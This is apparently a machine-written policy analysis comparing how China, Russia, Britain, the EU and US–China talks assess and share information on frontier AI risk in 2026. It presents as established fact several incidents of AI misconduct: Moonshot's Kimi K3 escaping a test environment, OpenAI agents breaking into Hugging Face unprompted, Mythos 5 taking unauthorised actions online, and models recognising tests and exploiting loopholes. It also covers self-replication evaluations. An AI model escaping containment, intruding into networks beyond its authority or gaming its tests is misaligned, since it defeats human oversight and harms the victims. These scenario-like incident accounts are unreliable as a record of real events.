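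The industry ministry also runs a national database of software vulnerabilities. In July the database carried a warning about a backdoor in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to Global Times' *Emerging risks, 'backdoor' incident point to necessity of fairer, inclusive AI*, Anthropic had acknowledged adding tracking code to catch people who copied its models. The database can evidently spread a warning quickly, though this one was about an American company spying on users, not a model out of control.

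In an article published on 13 September, State Security Minister Chen Yixin called for a platform to supervise AI safety and better early warning of risks. 經濟通's *國家安全部部長撰文談AI發展六大風險挑戰，促建立並完善安監平台* (2026) lists the six dangers he described. The first is hostile forces using fake videos and automated accounts to threaten China's political system. The second is cyberattacks, and he gives Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples. Thorbecke notes in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* that Chen doesn't mention human extinction.

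China has no close equivalent of the American testing center. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities and state-backed institutes formed in early 2025, represents the country in talks with foreign safety institutes, but it has no known legal right to examine unreleased models.

The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has done some of the most relevant testing, using a framework it wrote with Concordia AI. The framework has yellow lines for early warning and red lines for unacceptable danger. In results published in July 2025, none of the models tested had crossed a red line, or the yellow line for hacking. For biology and chemistry, the laboratory couldn't rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line. It tested them at least nine months before Anthropic announced Mythos, so the results are a poor guide to the present danger.

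Researchers have since begun working on the risk of escaped AI agents. At a forum in Shanghai in July 2026, they presented technical tools, graded safety standards and emergency plans, according to Dainik Hawk's *शांगहाई में एआई सिक्योरिटी गवर्नेंस की कई उपलब्धियां जारी हुईं* (2026). A month later, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, escaped from a test environment while British testers were evaluating it.

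### Beijing's reasons for rejecting an American slowdown

Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry first replied to the American calls by complaining about fearmongering, but the next day he said that the speed of AI development made it more important to strengthen safeguards promptly and prevent AI from "getting out of control". ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) quotes him as saying that no country or company can find effective solutions alone, and that the United Nations should play the main role.

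State newspapers were harsher. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that China Daily called the American executives' appeals a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance. Global Times called them a "Cold War playbook", a phrase that TechRadar attributed to Beijing. Global Times also argued that excluding China would make loss of control more likely, because developers would have to learn more by trial and error. That argument is reasonable, since a Chinese engineer can't copy a safety fix that an American company keeps secret.

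青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026) gives the fullest statement of the Chinese position in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on global AI governance in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. Qing Yuan cites World Bank figures that a few rich countries have 87 percent of large models, 86 percent of AI start-ups and 91 percent of the industry's venture capital. On this view, developing countries have a right to catch up. A slowdown that held every country to the same pace would preserve the ranking that developing countries object to.

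Export controls are central to the essay's argument that certain countries are stretching the idea of national security, splitting the AI supply chain and destroying the trust that joint risk assessment needs. TC260 also lists export controls among the safety risks of AI, because they can cut off chips, software and services. Amodei's view that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger gives Beijing some reason for suspicion.

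China restricts exports too. On 16 October its commerce ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of controlled exports, and companies immediately had to register before exporting them. Technology already made public in open-source releases or academic papers is exempt. According to 联合早报's *中国国常会：加强风险研判评估 守牢AI安全底线*, the ministry said the technologies could help people attack critical infrastructure, or that malicious groups could obtain them. American officials defend their own controls in much the same way, so Beijing can't be objecting to export controls as such.

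Chinese researchers can be just as distrustful. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* quotes Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek, who expects AI to match him at his own speciality within a year. He keeps working because he thinks other companies would build the same systems if he stopped, and he especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI.

Qing Yuan proposes speeding up governance instead of slowing AI. Officials would use AI to find vulnerabilities, assess risks and respond to emergencies, so that control kept pace with the technology. Countries would begin by cooperating on less sensitive matters, such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief, and build trust from there. The aim, like Amodei's, is to let safety catch up, but the plan depends on governments moving much faster than they usually do. Qing Yuan complains in the same essay that agreeing on a single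 global technical standard often takes years.

### How much weight to give the Qiushi essay

The same essay, published on 16 November, contains the passage that attracted the most attention abroad. Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival.

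Sheehan calls the journal essay's language on existential risk the strongest in so authoritative an outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). jacquesthibs cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and that it doesn't call for a slowdown. He also notes that some Chinese readers understand the term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of intelligence.

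Other evidence suggests that the passage wasn't a slip. Qiushi's website (求是网) ran it again 11 days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), and Xi had said in July that AI should always remain under human control. Still, the warning takes up one sentence in a long essay that spends far more space on inequality, fragmented rules and geopolitics. The warning shows that the Party's editors consider extinction a respectable worry, but it is much weaker evidence that the leadership would give up any growth to prevent it.

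Chinese companies don't appear to have taken it as an instruction to hold back. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu (Z.ai) wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

### What the authorities could detect

A dangerous new ability would probably appear first in an American model, since Chinese models are some months behind. That lag gives the Chinese government a little time to prepare for similar abilities in Chinese models, but only if the American developer publishes what it finds. Chinese officials have no right to test a closed American model, and Anthropic refuses to sell to companies based in China.

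Chinese regulators are better placed to examine a Chinese model before its public launch. With the test accounts they already receive, they could measure the model's hacking ability or ask it for help with a pathogen, as American and British testers do. The law already lets them delay the launch, so they mainly lack the right tests, enough skilled staff and a much higher pass mark.

Regulators have more difficulty seeing what a company does with a model before releasing it. A developer that uses a new model only for its own research isn't offering a public service and so has no obvious duty to file it. In May 2024 the Chinese technology site 36kr counted 305 models in the country, of which only about 45 percent had completed a filing. Sixty came from research institutions that may never have meant to release them. If Zhipu's next model did begin to train its successor, the CAC might not learn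 of it through the filing system until the successor was ready for customers.

The system also would not show whether a company had kept a promise to slow down, because none of the five documents in a filing is meant to record training dates or compute use. The planned law could require companies to report both, but a company that relied on smuggled American chips would have a strong reason to leave those chips out, especially if Beijing might share the figures with Washington.

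Officials could still demand the records from a company they suspected, and a company that needs their approval for its next product would find it hard to refuse. Foreigners couldn't be sure of learning what the officials found. Chinese standards allow for outside safety assessments, but the government hasn't proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies.

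## How the Russian government assesses AI risk

Russian companies don't build the most capable AI models, so the Russian government can't question the developers of those models as American and Chinese officials can. It has to judge the newest systems from what foreigners publish or sell, or from what is leaked or stolen from them. Russia's security agencies take a close interest in AI but do much of their work in secret. The public evidence of how the government assesses AI risk is mostly speeches, along with a law that the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed in July 2026.

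### Who sets policy

In November 2025 President Putin ordered his government and his own administration to create a headquarters for the AI industry. According to KKMP's *Establishment of a headquarters in Russia to lead the AI industry* (2025), he thought an existing analytical centre lacked the administrative resources for the job.

Putin appointed a presidential commission on AI in February 2026. Meduza's *Putin appoints FSB chief, defense minister, and his ex-bodyguard* (2026) lists the defence minister, the head of the Federal Security Service (FSB) and German Gref, who runs Sberbank, among its members. The commission mainly coordinates the introduction of AI, but Putin also told it to analyse "key risks and threats" and coordinate the response. The people promoting AI are therefore also in charge of judging its dangers. Gref's bank, for example, makes GigaChat, one of Russia's main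 language models.

In December 2025, Putin met the permanent members of the Security Council, with the heads of the FSB and the foreign intelligence service present, and the defence minister gave the report (Mail.ru's *Путин на совещании Совбеза обсудил допмеры развития ИИ*). They met to discuss how to develop AI further for defence and national security, so the discussion started from what Russia could gain from AI.

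The national AI strategy runs until 2030. GZERO Media's *Putin takes aim at West's "AI monopoly"* reports that in November 2023 Putin warned against a Western monopoly in AI and promised a much more ambitious version of the strategy. He amended it in 2024. On 26 November 2026, at Sberbank's annual AI Journey conference, he proposed extending it to 2036 and adding a national action plan. Expert's *Владимир Путин предложил обновить стратегию развития ИИ до 2036 года* reports that the commission will draft both. The drafts should show whether the commission's work on risk has had any effect.

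### A law about where models come from

An early draft of the AI law would have given officials more information about how models behave. Digital Watch's *Russia advances draft AI regulation framework* describes this draft, which was open for consultation until April 2026 and required operators to test their systems for uses that might break Russian law. Federal bodies responsible for protecting information would also have checked the security of "trusted" models. These bodies were probably the Federal Service for Technical and Export Control (FSTEC), which sets security rules for state computer systems, and perhaps the FSB.

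A presidential council on civil law criticised the first draft of the AI law, and the Duma passed a much lighter text on 8 July, 13 days after receiving it. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls the law a framework that mainly gives developers incentives. According to www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026), the drafters dropped compulsory labelling of AI content and left responsibility for what a model produces to later rules. Some security requirements remained for developers who want state support.

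Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026) describe the two favoured categories in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*. A "sovereign" model must be made entirely by a Russian developer, while a "national" model may contain openly licensed foreign components. Both must process users' data in Russian-owned data centres in Russia and comply with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

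The government may require certain systems to use only these models. Prime Minister Mishustin said in October that this would apply in sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Песков констатировал стремление ряда стран к использованию ИИ в качестве оружия* (2026). The power was due to start on 1 March 2027. Systems using other models by then would have until September 2032 to switch, provided they kept their data in Russia, so foreign models could stay in some sensitive areas for five and a half years after the power starts.

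The law covers general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters that match or exceed people at intellectual tasks. A billion parameters is small for a language model, so the threshold doesn't separate dangerous models from the rest. An official applying the law's criteria would learn who built a model, where it keeps its data and whether its answers suit the state, but not whether it could break into a power station's network or hide its aims during a test.

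A Russian company could perhaps qualify for the national category by adapting a Chinese open-weight model, if it did enough of the development itself. Any hidden fault in the original might survive the adaptation, and the Russian developer might not know about it, so officials would have to test for such faults directly.

Other Russian institutions might help with this, including a consortium for AI safety research and a centre for trusted AI at the Institute for System Programming. The industry's code of ethics is voluntary, so officials can't use it to force a company to hand over test results.

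### What officials say they fear

Putin's most persistent worry is dependence on foreigners. In November he said Russia must never again be in a position "where a 'button' is pressed on us and everything stops working altogether" (translation from TASS's *IN BRIEF*). He thought it equally dangerous for foreigners to use software covertly in their own interests. The fear of a shutdown is reasonable, because a Russian hospital or factory that relied on an American model could lose access to it as suddenly as Anthropic's customers lost access to theirs in June.

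Putin also fears the influence of foreign models, saying that a model trained on foreign values imperceptibly passes them on to millions of users. A year earlier he had told the same conference that language models could influence the views of entire nations, Bryanski (2025) reports in *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force*. On 1 October 2026, at the Valdai Club, an annual foreign policy forum, he warned that people might use algorithms to make everyone alike, which he called "digital totalitarianism" (Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Путин предупредил об опасности цифрового тоталитаризма* (2026)). His own government wants to check models for traditional values, so he seems to object mainly to other people choosing the values.

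#### Cyberattacks

On 22 September Putin called the spread of AI the main challenge in information and communications. Three weeks later he held a closed meeting on cybersecurity and asked the security services to work more closely with telephone companies, banks and internet firms. CNews's *Путин призвал повысить координацию спецслужб с бизнесом* (2026) cites figures from the Russian security company Positive Technologies showing that attempted intrusions using AI rose about fivefold between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 1.7 million. Their share of all attacks rose from 1.1 to 5.6 percent.

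Those figures imply about 31 million attacks of all kinds in the second quarter and about 30 million in the third. The total hardly changed, so attackers may have begun using AI for attacks they would have made anyway. AI could have made each attack more dangerous, but the count doesn't measure that. A security company also gains when its customers are frightened, although CNews says Kaspersky and the international company ESET saw similar growth.

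By late November, Putin was saying that specialists called October a "black October" because of the surge in AI attacks. The Russian government has its own evidence of these attacks, because Russian companies can monitor Russian networks without a foreign laboratory's permission.

#### War and accidents

Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin spokesman, said on 14 October that some states were trying to turn AI into a weapon. Russia is presumably doing the same, since Putin has ordered its armed forces to introduce AI faster.

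At Valdai, Putin gave the example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who correctly suspected a fault when an early-warning system indicated in September 1983 that America had launched nuclear missiles. Putin said any algorithm would have treated the signal as grounds for a retaliatory strike (Channel Five's *Путин: остановить технический прогресс нельзя*). That is too sweeping, since engineers could design an algorithm to discount a warning from a single sensor. But he is right that an automated system could leave nobody able to hesitate.

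Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of the Security Council, warned on 14 September about AI that runs large factories or transport hubs. In Vedomosti's *Путин рассказал о последствиях цифрового тоталитаризма* (2026), he says an error could destroy a nuclear power station or make aircraft collide. His concern is that unreliable software is given too much control, and strict rules on where people may use AI would greatly reduce that risk.

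#### Loss of control

Putin came closer to Amodei's concern in the same Valdai speech. According to M24's *Путин назвал "цифровой тоталитаризм" при развитии ИИ антигуманным* (2026), he listed war, environmental collapse and losing control of technological processes already under way as possible routes to universal destruction. He also said that AI had already been seen making decisions based on its own idea of what was expedient, in both civilian and military use.

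His remedy, proposed in November, is a list of actions that AI agents could not carry out without a person. Vedomosti quotes him as saying in the same speech that Russia must control the safety and behaviour of its own models. The list would help with agents in banks and ministries. It would help much less with an agent that ignores its instructions, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, unless engineers also made it technically impossible for agents to take those actions alone. In his published remarks he says little about AI that speeds up AI research, which was Amodei's main reason for wanting to slow down.

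### The reply to calls for a slowdown

Kirill Dmitriev, Putin's envoy for foreign investment, gave the first official reaction on 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay. He wrote, "You can't put the genie back in the bottle" (TASS's *Slowing AI development no longer appears possible*). Dmitriev runs a state investment fund and is not a security official, so his post alone would be weak evidence of policy.

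At Valdai, Putin noted that people were discussing whether to slow research to keep technology under human control, and answered that history shows technical progress can't be stopped. In November he said much the same about attempts to block AI.

Both men argued that a slowdown wouldn't work, but that doesn't tell us whether they would want one that did. Russia would have a chance to catch up if only America and China slowed down, but it would stay behind if everyone slowed to the same rate. China has the same complaint, though it is stronger in Russia's case. Putin also wants AI to make up for Russia's shortage of workers, so he has a reason to oppose any limit that applied to Russian companies.

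In February, before the summer's incidents, the Kremlin was more relaxed about AI than it later became. Peskov compared fear of AI to the English revolts against the first machines, and was sure that people would come to accept AI too (Gazeta.ru's *Песков провел параллель между опасениями с ИИ и появлением ткацких станков* (2026)). By October Putin was saying it would be good to work out rules for AI in time, in the interests of all humanity, though he didn't specify what they should be.

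He was more specific about war, where he wants an international discussion among professionals on how to limit the most destructive methods. China wants the United Nations to lead on AI, but it is less clear that he would. In the same speech he complained that the UN is run far less democratically than its founders intended, according to RTVI's *«Нельзя превращаться в музей былого величия»* (2026). His complaint was about the UN as a whole, and Russia may still prefer it to a body run by Washington and Beijing.

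### What Moscow can see from outside

Open-weight models are Russia's best source of evidence on AI risk. Its specialists can download a model such as GLM-5.3, remove the safeguards and measure how well it hacks, without telling anyone. Since open-weight models trail the frontier by some months, the results also give a rough idea of what the best American models could do earlier in the year. The results are weak evidence of how well aligned the American models are, because other companies trained those models using different methods.

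Russians can also use some closed foreign models. Putin complained in November about employees who use them at work without permission, and an intelligence officer could presumably get an account. But customers can use these models only with the safeguards on, while many American government testers can use them with the safeguards off.

The Russian government may become less able to assess advanced models. Dmitry Peskov, Putin's envoy for digital development (not the Kremlin spokesman of the same name), said in July that the American and Chinese governments had begun to restrict access to these models, and that the world was dividing into those with access and those without (Vesti's *Песков рассказал о роли человека в новой реальности ИИ* (2026)). Withholding a model protects other countries from its misuse, but it also makes it harder for their governments to know what the model can do.

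Russian officials can get some of the information they lack from published research, such as METR's account of the Hugging Face attack and its estimate that Anthropic has doubled its speed. But they can't read the evidence that Anthropic removed or question the company's staff. A suspicious government might reasonably wonder whether the removed evidence is more alarming than the rest, or whether Anthropic has exaggerated the danger to help its sales.

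Espionage could answer some of these questions. Spies might learn when a training run began or steal a model's parameters. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say how much Russia has obtained. Even from a stolen model, Russia would learn only what one system could do, and it would need a continuing source inside the company to know how quickly the next one was being developed.

Russia couldn't easily tell whether an American or Chinese slowdown was real. It might notice that new releases had become rarer, but a company that was secretly racing could also be withholding its models.

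### A country outside the agreement

An agreement between America and China could probably survive a year or two without Russia. Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026) reports Putin saying that the most advanced models keep getting more expensive and need huge new investment. He also names electricity, power grids and complex components as bottlenecks. In October, Mishustin counted 42 data centres under construction, with investment of more than 280 billion roubles. That is a few billion dollars, while Anthropic alone has made deals for $500 billion of computing power.

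Russia would matter more the longer a pause lasted. If better methods cut the compute needed by two thirds each year, a training run that takes 29,000 chips today would take about 120 after five years, the length of Plan A's pause. This estimate excludes the chips needed for experiments and assumes that somebody discovers the methods during the pause. Still, the two great powers couldn't safely ignore a third country for a decade just because it has few chips today.

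Russia could also undermine an agreement without building anything itself. A company that wanted to escape American or Chinese inspectors might rent a data centre there, and smugglers might send chips through the country. The United States and China could limit both by tracking chips wherever they went, but they would need Russia's consent to inspect a site there.

They might get that consent in exchange for access to AI. Maxim Oreshkin, who co-chairs Putin's commission, said in July that AI should remain available to all countries, according to a headline on Vesti. The leading powers could offer Russia reliable use of capable models, or a share in the safety research, if it declared its chips and admitted inspectors. But access that a foreign government could withdraw would revive Putin's fear of the button, so he would probably ask for the models' parameters. Handing those over would weaken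 the agreement's protection against misuse, because nobody could take them back.

A promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launches might be easier to negotiate, given how Putin tells the story of Petrov. It wouldn't slow AI development and would be very hard to verify, since no nuclear power is likely to let foreigners examine its launch systems.

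## Britain, the European Union and information shared between governments

Britain has no law that obliges OpenAI or Anthropic to hand over new models, but its government testers often examine them before the public can use them. The European Union has such a law but could not enforce it until August 2026. The American and Chinese governments, which have authority over nearly all the leading developers, have agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents but haven't yet said what counts as one.

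### Britain: testing by agreement

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models since November 2023. Companies give it access voluntarily, and in return AISI tells them what it finds. Its budget is about eight times that of the American testing center. By the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 models but had mostly shared the results inside government and with the companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

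AISI's tests cover hacking, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, the strength of safeguards, and influence over people, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). AISI published its first overview of the results on 18 December 2025.

#### Hacking

The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the average model completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can finish alone, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

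After a year, the tasks would be about 2.8 times as long if their length doubled every eight months, and about 5.9 times as long if it doubled every 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. AISI doesn't know whether they mark the start of a faster trend, and results from two models on a narrow set of tasks aren't enough to tell.

This kind of evidence also goes out of date quickly. The overview published in December used a growth rate that AISI itself abandoned two months later.

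#### Biology

AISI's studies found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a language model's help, and that models are much better than PhD-level experts at working out why an experiment failed. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* adds that models might cut the design of a plasmid, a ring of DNA that carries genes into a cell, from weeks to days. In a separate test, non-experts with a model were almost five times as likely to write a workable procedure for recreating a virus as those with only the internet.

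The laboratory results matter more because they address the common objection that a good plan may fail when someone tries to carry it out. They still don't show how many people would attempt an attack, or whether a novice could complete every step.

In October 2026 the AI Security Institute tested one of the more promising defences, which is to leave dangerous data out of the training of open-weight biology models. Its researchers found that this worked and did little damage to the models' other abilities. But people might undo it with further training, so it is useful for delaying misuse but doubtful as a permanent barrier.

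#### Autonomy

The AI Security Institute assesses the risk of losing control of AI with simplified versions of tasks that a runaway AI would need to carry out, such as copying itself to other computers or doing AI research. The institute reports that success on its self-replication tasks rose from about 5 percent in 2023 to about 60 percent in 2025. These tasks leave out much of what would make self-replication hard in practice, including defenders trying to stop it. Because they test a model's ability to copy itself, they also provide little evidence about whether it would do so.

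AISI's main weakness is that a company can refuse to give it access, or give it too late to be useful. AISI also can't block a release. Because it depends on companies' cooperation, it has some reason not to embarrass them, though it has published awkward findings, including the unauthorised actions that Mythos 5 took when testers gave it internet access.

### The European Union: a right to ask

The EU's AI Act relies on legal duties. The European Commission enforces them through its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have the heaviest duties, and the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such a risk.

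- Notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of knowing that it will.
- Test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any serious risks.
- Protect the model against theft.
- Keep technical documents and give them to the Office on request.
- Report serious incidents "without undue delay".

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then. The Office has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can make a developer restrict or withdraw the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

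Four months is too short to judge how readily the Office will use these powers. A demand for documents can also stay confidential, so outsiders could easily miss the first one.

The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's, so it is more likely to cover models like those Kaplan says were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. It will also become outdated as training methods improve, but the Commission can add a model to the list based on what the model can do.

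Under the notification rule, an American company that plans to sell a very large model in Europe has to tell the European Commission about it, perhaps before training ends. The company has had no equivalent duty to tell the US federal government since Trump revoked Biden's order. During a slowdown, these notifications would help officials notice when large training runs were still going ahead.

#### How fast the Office would hear of an accident

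A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines that specify what "undue delay" means. Companies that sign it, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promise to make a first report within two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, within 10 for a death and within 15 for certain other harms.

Under the five-day rule, OpenAI would have had until 24 July to report the agents' attack on Hugging Face, if the attack counted as such a breach. Lawyers could dispute that, because the law is written mainly for models on the European market and these models were being tested. In any case, the Office could not have enforced the duty until 2 August.

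The focus on the market leaves a gap that matters for loss of control. A company might use a model only for its own research and never offer it in Europe. The Office could then learn a lot about the successor the company eventually sold but little about the model that helped build it.

| | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Source of information | AISI's own tests | Notifications, documents and incident reports from companies, plus the Office's own evaluations |
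| Legal force | None; companies can refuse | Binding, with fines and the power to restrict or withdraw a model |
| Speed | Often before release, if the company agrees | Two weeks for notifications and 2 to 15 days for incidents under the code; a contested evaluation could take much longer |

The two approaches would work better together. AISI's testers would benefit from a right of access, and the AI Office needs people who can judge companies' risk assessments.

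### Pooling the science

Governments already share some of this work. The United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore and several other countries formed a network of government AI institutes in November 2024. Its members run the same tests on the same models and compare results, partly to find out how much a score depends on who runs the test. China is not a member. Smaller groups can cooperate more closely, as the British and American testers did when they examined Kimi K3 together in July 2026.

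The International AI Safety Report reaches more countries because it relies on published research. More than 30 countries support it, and the 2026 edition found growing concern about deepfakes, biological weapons and cyberattacks, according to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*.

The International AI Safety Report, in its February 2026 edition, acknowledges that these risks are poorly measured. It warns that a model's results in tests before release don't reliably predict how it will behave in use. It also found that models had become more likely to recognise a test and to exploit loopholes in it, so testers could miss a dangerous ability. Mythos and the summer's break-ins came after that edition and have mostly strengthened the warning.

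The United Nations has its own scientific panel, with 40 members who serve as individuals. They summarise existing research for governments each year, but they can't test a model or demand a company's records, so they can't report on recent events inside laboratories. The United States voted against appointing them, while China wants the UN to play the main role in governing AI. The panel could help countries with no testers of their own, including Russia, agree on what scientists know.

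### The hotline between Washington and Beijing

That would require the American and Chinese governments to talk to each other directly. They held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that Biden and Xi affirmed later that year that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but the Geneva channel didn't continue under the next American president.

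Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks on AI in May 2026 (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for reporting incidents when he met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September.

The US and Chinese governments each published an account of what their leaders agreed there. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet. The Chinese account is *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

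| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Hotline | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral communication channel for "AI incidents" |

The texts are nearly identical apart from the name they give the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call it super intelligence. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the Chinese ministry said only that it respected the American wording, and went on using its own. The difference is harmless in itself, but An ninh Thủ đô's *Mỹ - Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* points out that neither side has defined the other important word, "incident", or said which agency will answer the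 hotline.

Trump seemed to attach little importance to the subject. He said the two leaders had spent little time on it, and most of that time on the name. Before the summit he had written that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)).

#### What the hotline is for

The best argument for a hotline is that it could prevent a mistake about who is attacking. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company without anyone telling them to, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, Beijing might think the American government had attacked. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either side would convince the other that such a break-in wasn't a government attack.

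A government can't warn others about an incident before it knows of it, though. OpenAI took about a week to notice what its agents were doing. If the victim had been in China, the Chinese would probably have found the intruders before the US government had anything to tell them. No federal law requires companies to report such incidents, so the US government might have found out even later.

*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists what the November talks between China and the US needed to settle. It says the two governments should agree on what counts as a major risk, which incidents each must report and how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if one of them doesn't comply. The account argues that without reports, nobody can build the record of cases needed to understand how the risks are changing. It also quotes Jerry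 McNerney, a California state senator who thinks his state could start cooperating with China sooner than the federal government.

Godek and Elmgren offer a model for the talks in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. American and Chinese officers have long met under an agreement on safety at sea, and such meetings tend to last when they are regular, narrow in scope and useful to both sides. The failure of the Geneva channel suggests that career officials should run the talks, so that the dialogue can outlast an election.

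#### November

By 10 November Bessent expected the United States and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement.

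In September Trump agreed to the dialogue and the hotline but was reluctant to add guardrails, because he wanted to preserve the American lead. On 20 November he announced "joint guardrails" with Xi. "Problem is, it may be too super," he said of the technology, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The change weakens any claim that a joint slowdown is politically impossible, but he gave no details. Before the meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution had said that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

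The two governments had set 27 November for the next round of the dialogue, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Russia isn't part of the dialogue. Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, but the three agreed only to keep discussing nuclear risks.

### Why governments hold information back

These arrangements all depend on companies, because companies know the most about their own models. AISI sees only what a company shows it. The AI Office can demand more, but it has to know what to ask for. Governments can share only the information they have, and they hesitate to share it because it might help a rival catch up.

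How much sharing information would help the other side depends on the information. Warning them that AI agents have escaped and may be inside a foreign network reveals very little about how to build AI. In an article for Tsinghua University's security research centre, CISS, Xiao Qian of the university makes a similar case for starting with criminals and terrorists, whom both governments want to stop.

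Sharing test methods carries a less obvious risk, because a set of hacking exercises with automatic scoring can also be used to train a model. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 in much this way. A government that shared its best hacking test might therefore help a rival improve its next model. Officials could share the results and keep the exercises secret, but then the other side would have to take the results on trust.

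The records needed to verify a slowdown are the most sensitive, because they would show when a company trained its models, how it used its chips and perhaps which methods worked. Anthropic kept such details out of METR's public report, and Trump is just as unwilling to share American advances with China.

Both governments are still trying to hold each other back while they talk. The Commerce Department tightened controls on advanced chips on 16 November, two days before the Shenzhen summit began, and Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Amodei welcomes the hotline but also wants to keep the export controls.

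David Edelman, who has taken part in unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua, says in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) that the talks rest on "mutual interest" and not on trust. The American and Chinese governments both have an interest in learning quickly that an attack was an accident. But the leading country has much less interest in revealing how its companies train their models, and a pause would require it to reveal some of that.
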